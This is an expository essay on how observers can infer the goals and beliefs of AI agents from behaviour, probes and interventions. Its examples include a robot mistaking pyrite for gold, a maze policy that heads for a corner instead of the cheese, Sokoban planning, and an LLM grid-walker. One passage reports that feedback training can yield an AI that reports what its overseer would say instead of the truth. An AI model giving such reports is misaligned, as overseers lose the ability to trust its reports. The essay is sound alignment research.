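The left-hand labeling contains the robot's estimates, and the right-hand one contains the facts. If the robot digs up pyrite, crosses a blank cell and reaches the depot, the label traces are {gold}, { }, {depot} and {pyrite}, { }, {depot}. Both machines move to "has something to deliver" at the first step and finish at the third. The same holds for any other route, so both predict the same behavior everywhere in the mine, and more recordings from it cannot distinguish them. Shehab and colleagues (2026) define policy-equivalence for pairs of a machine and a labeling, and these two pairs meet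 that definition.

The observer could also label both minerals {glitter} and use the machine "glitter, then depot". This differs from the left-hand column only in the name of one symbol. A search that recovers machines up to renaming would therefore treat "mistakes pyrite for gold" and "wants glitter" as the same solution.

New situations can separate them:

| New situation | Wants gold | Wants anything that glitters |
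|---|---|---|
| Crumpled tin foil lies near the robot | Leaves it | Takes it to the depot |
| Mud covers a lump of gold that the robot has already seen | Digs it out | Ignores it |
| The drill reports which mineral it hit | Keeps digging after hitting pyrite | Takes the pyrite to the depot |

Some results are more informative than others. If the robot delivers pyrite despite the drill's report, it may want glitter, or it may want gold but be unable to interpret the report. If it leaves the foil, it doesn't want everything that glitters, but it could still want everything that glitters and is yellow.

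Uncertain beliefs make it even harder to identify the propositions an agent acts on. A robot that values gold at 1 and gives a cell a 0.6 chance of containing gold expects 0.6 from a dig, as does a robot that knows the cell contains pyrite and values pyrite at 0.6. To tell them apart, the observer can look for hedging. Suppose there are two pyrite cells and each robot values a load by the best thing in it. If the uncertain robot treats the two chances as independent, digging in both cells raises its chance of having gold to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would take up to three extra steps to dig in both, because 0.84 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.61. The robot that knows the cells contain pyrite gains nothing from the second. But a third robot, which values one piece of pyrite at 0.6 and two at 0.84, would make the same detour as the uncertain one.

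### Mistakes and goals can be traded against each other

A general result explains why a third robot was available. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer who knows the policy π exactly looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

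When the agent in the mine digs in pyrite, we can attribute this to its planner, by saying it wants gold and mistakes pyrite for it, or to its reward, by saying it wants anything that glitters.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because one can build them from π with a few extra instructions:

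- The reward is always 0, and the planner outputs π regardless. This agent has no goal.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This agent is perfectly self-defeating.

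A realistic account of an agent with particular biases takes more instructions, so a preference for simplicity disfavors it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a realistic account gives another pair that fits the agent's behavior and is about equally simple. For the mining robot, the reversed pair would describe an agent that hates gold and reliably fails to avoid it.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also wrote about people, whose planner nobody designed. An observer of an artificial agent may have its training code, which rules out many planners. Shehab and colleagues fix the planner by assuming that the agent is optimal apart from a known preference for randomness, which rules out the self-defeating agents. But if the labeling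 is also unknown, the mistakes can be in the labeling instead, as they are in the left-hand labeling in the mine.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their result from a better-known ambiguity, in which several reward functions make the same policy optimal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that watching an optimal agent in enough environments can resolve that ambiguity, apart from harmless changes of scale. When the agent's rationality is unknown, more environments may not be enough. The tin foil adds to what the observer knows about the robot's policy, but the longer policy also has absurd pairs. The observer needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which behavior alone can't supply.

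*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model is accurate in the environment where the agent is observed. The paper then calculates what an observer can predict under that assumption. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has an exact model of how each affects ordinary patients. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models that agree on all the existing data imply opposite treatment choices for these patients.

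With utility between 0 and 1, the data show only that the AI considers the second treatment at most 0.8 better and at most 0.4 worse than the first, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the AI pursues its own concept of health instead of the biomarker the observer records. If the AI's concept applies in at least 90% of the cases where the biomarker indicates health, the limits widen to 0.82 and 0.64. If nobody knows how the two are related, the limits are 1 in both directions and the AI's behavior gives no information about the choice. Data from further environments narrow the range. If the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, they can't rule out any choice.

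### Diamonds and pictures

Writers on the online forum LessWrong have discussed the same mismatch, asking how to give an agent a goal when its concepts may differ from its designers'. The article *ontology identification* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. The AI's model of the world represents carbon as a basic object of type 6, so the programmers write a goal that counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Then the AI discovers that atoms have parts, and its best model of the world no longer contains basic objects of type 6.

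Intuitively, the AI should now count nuclei with six protons. The article calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the old goal. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the programmers' concept of "diamond" doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

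An observer who watches such an AI pile up ordinary diamonds faces this problem in reverse. "Makes diamond" fits everything the AI has done so far, but the observer's concept of diamond may include carbon-14 when the AI's doesn't. The AI's concept can also change. According to the article, an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, so a goal inferred while the agent is still learning may go out of date.

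*The Pointers Problem*, a forum essay on learning human values, looks at people's choices instead. An AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person ranks the two about equally, despite strongly preferring the world without it. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI trained on such rankings would optimize people's estimates of what they value, and so would treat unseen suffering as if it didn't exist. This is the pyrite case with a person as the miner. People want gold but have to choose by what looks like gold, so a learner that labels the pictures will conclude that they want things that look like gold.

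### Where the mismatch does no harm

The choice of propositions matters in situations that aren't on record, and those situations are usually why people want to know an agent's goal. It doesn't matter for predicting behavior in familiar conditions. Bellot and colleagues borrow an example in the style of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps predict what bears will do, whatever goes on in their brains. Similarly, the observer can use either machine to predict where the mining robot will dig next. If the environment is finite and the observer knows what the agent would do after every history, the observer can already predict everything the agent will do there.

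It also helps if the propositions are physical, because nobody disputes whether an agent is in cell (3,6) or whether an atom has the 79 protons that make it gold. But a precise definition settles when a proposition is true without showing that the agent responds to it. "Coffee" was well defined even though the agent remembered only whether it had entered column 3. Limiting the agent's inputs is a better safeguard. A robot that receives only its coordinates can't respond to whether something glitters, and the fewer distinctions its inputs allow, the fewer rival explanations there are for its behavior.

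The most practical way to check which propositions an agent acts on is to change the environment, which is easy in a simulator. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments outside its training. The aim is to predict from the pipeline alone how an agent will behave in environments it has never seen. Such tests can rule out any explanation that someone has thought of, provided the agent is competent enough for its failures to be informative.

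If the agent uses language, the observer could also ask it, but Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce honest answers. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, makes no mistakes, and rewards an AI for matching the labels. The AI can get full reward by learning to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, but these reports differ when bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The result holds even if the AI and the developers think in terms of the same variables. The problem is worse for an observer who asks "is this gold?" of an agent that has no concept of gold.

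### Readable is not the same as used

An observer who has a copy of the agent's network can examine its activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether a proposition is true. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the agent may not use it.

Suppose the mining robot's network reduces each cell to two numbers, a brightness g and a number m that distinguishes gold from pyrite, and the robot digs whenever g exceeds 0.5. A probe that reads m can separate gold from pyrite perfectly, but changing m never changes what the robot does. A causal test shows this by changing m and g one at a time and checking whether the robot still digs.

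Probes also depend on the observer's labels. If every glittering object in the probe's training data is gold, a probe for "gold" may learn to detect glitter (g) instead, and it will then report gold for tin foil. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

The theoretical result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) has the same limit. It proves that a policy able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in a fully observed environment must encode a model of that environment. The paper states that the result does not show how the agent uses the model.

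### Eleven channels for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

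The researchers first studied about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted its choice from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice isn't random. One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. In a maze, straight-line distance is nearly irrelevant to how hard the cheese is to reach, so a designer would have had little reason to put "the cheese looks close" in the vocabulary.

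They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations each. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

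In one test, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, as though the cheese were there. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability of each action along the direct path to the target was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the real cheese gave a higher average than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

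This is good evidence that "where the cheese is" is one of the propositions this agent acts on, and behavior alone could not have provided it. But the observer chose the name "cheese". To know whether these channels represent cheese or any small yellow object, someone would have to put other small yellow objects in the maze, as in the tin-foil test.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) studied an agent trained on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes. They guessed that the agent plans with two concepts for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never.

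Neither concept could be part of an ordinary labeling function, because its value depends on what the agent does later, and a square can therefore be labeled only after the episode is over.

The probes were deliberately weak, each reading the 32 activations at a single square with 160 adjustable weights. They predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board itself, which suggests that the agent, not the probes, had computed the concepts.

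For the causal test, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the test as a success if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

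| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights redirected the agent in about 30% of cases on average, with wide variation from one set of weights to another, so a few successful edits would have proved little. The difference is large enough to show that the agent uses something close to these two concepts, but not that it uses only these, since Bush and colleagues tested concepts they had chosen in advance. They also found the agent's plan but not its goal. A plan to push a box onto a target is compatible with the goal of getting boxes onto targets or the goal of ending the level.

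### A wrong map or a different goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to testing the pyrite question directly. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on grids written as text. When it took a wrong step, they wanted to know whether it was pursuing something else or was mistaken about the grid.

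The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then calculated the best action on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. For those steps, the maps support the explanation that the agent was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate representation of the grid better than behavior alone does.

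The figure is probably too high. There are only four actions, so a wrong map will sometimes recommend the agent's wrong step by chance. The agent's actions also matched the real grid more often (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%), which would be surprising if the reconstruction were exactly what the agent believed. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurry map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps explained more actions than the real grid did, though part of that gain is presumably because more candidates make more actions count as right.

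Another experiment left the ambiguity unresolved. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on a grid with no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were toward the key. Getting the key may have been a goal in itself, or the model may have wrongly predicted that the key would help. The researchers suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games, but that is compatible with both explanations.

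They also tried to change the model's behavior by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the formatting markers where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The actions changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The model might still use the map at the formatting markers, because copies elsewhere could make up for the edited one, but the probes' accuracy can't show whether it does.

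*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the same standard to the observer, a model that watches agents move and infers their beliefs and desires in separate channels. The model can predict an agent's destination correctly even if it hasn't separated the channels properly, because errors in one can cancel errors in the other. The test is therefore to edit one channel and compare the model's new prediction with where a simulated agent goes when given the same edited belief or desire. This requires an agent whose beliefs and desires someone can set directly, which is possible in a simulator but not yet for a trained network whose concepts are unknown.
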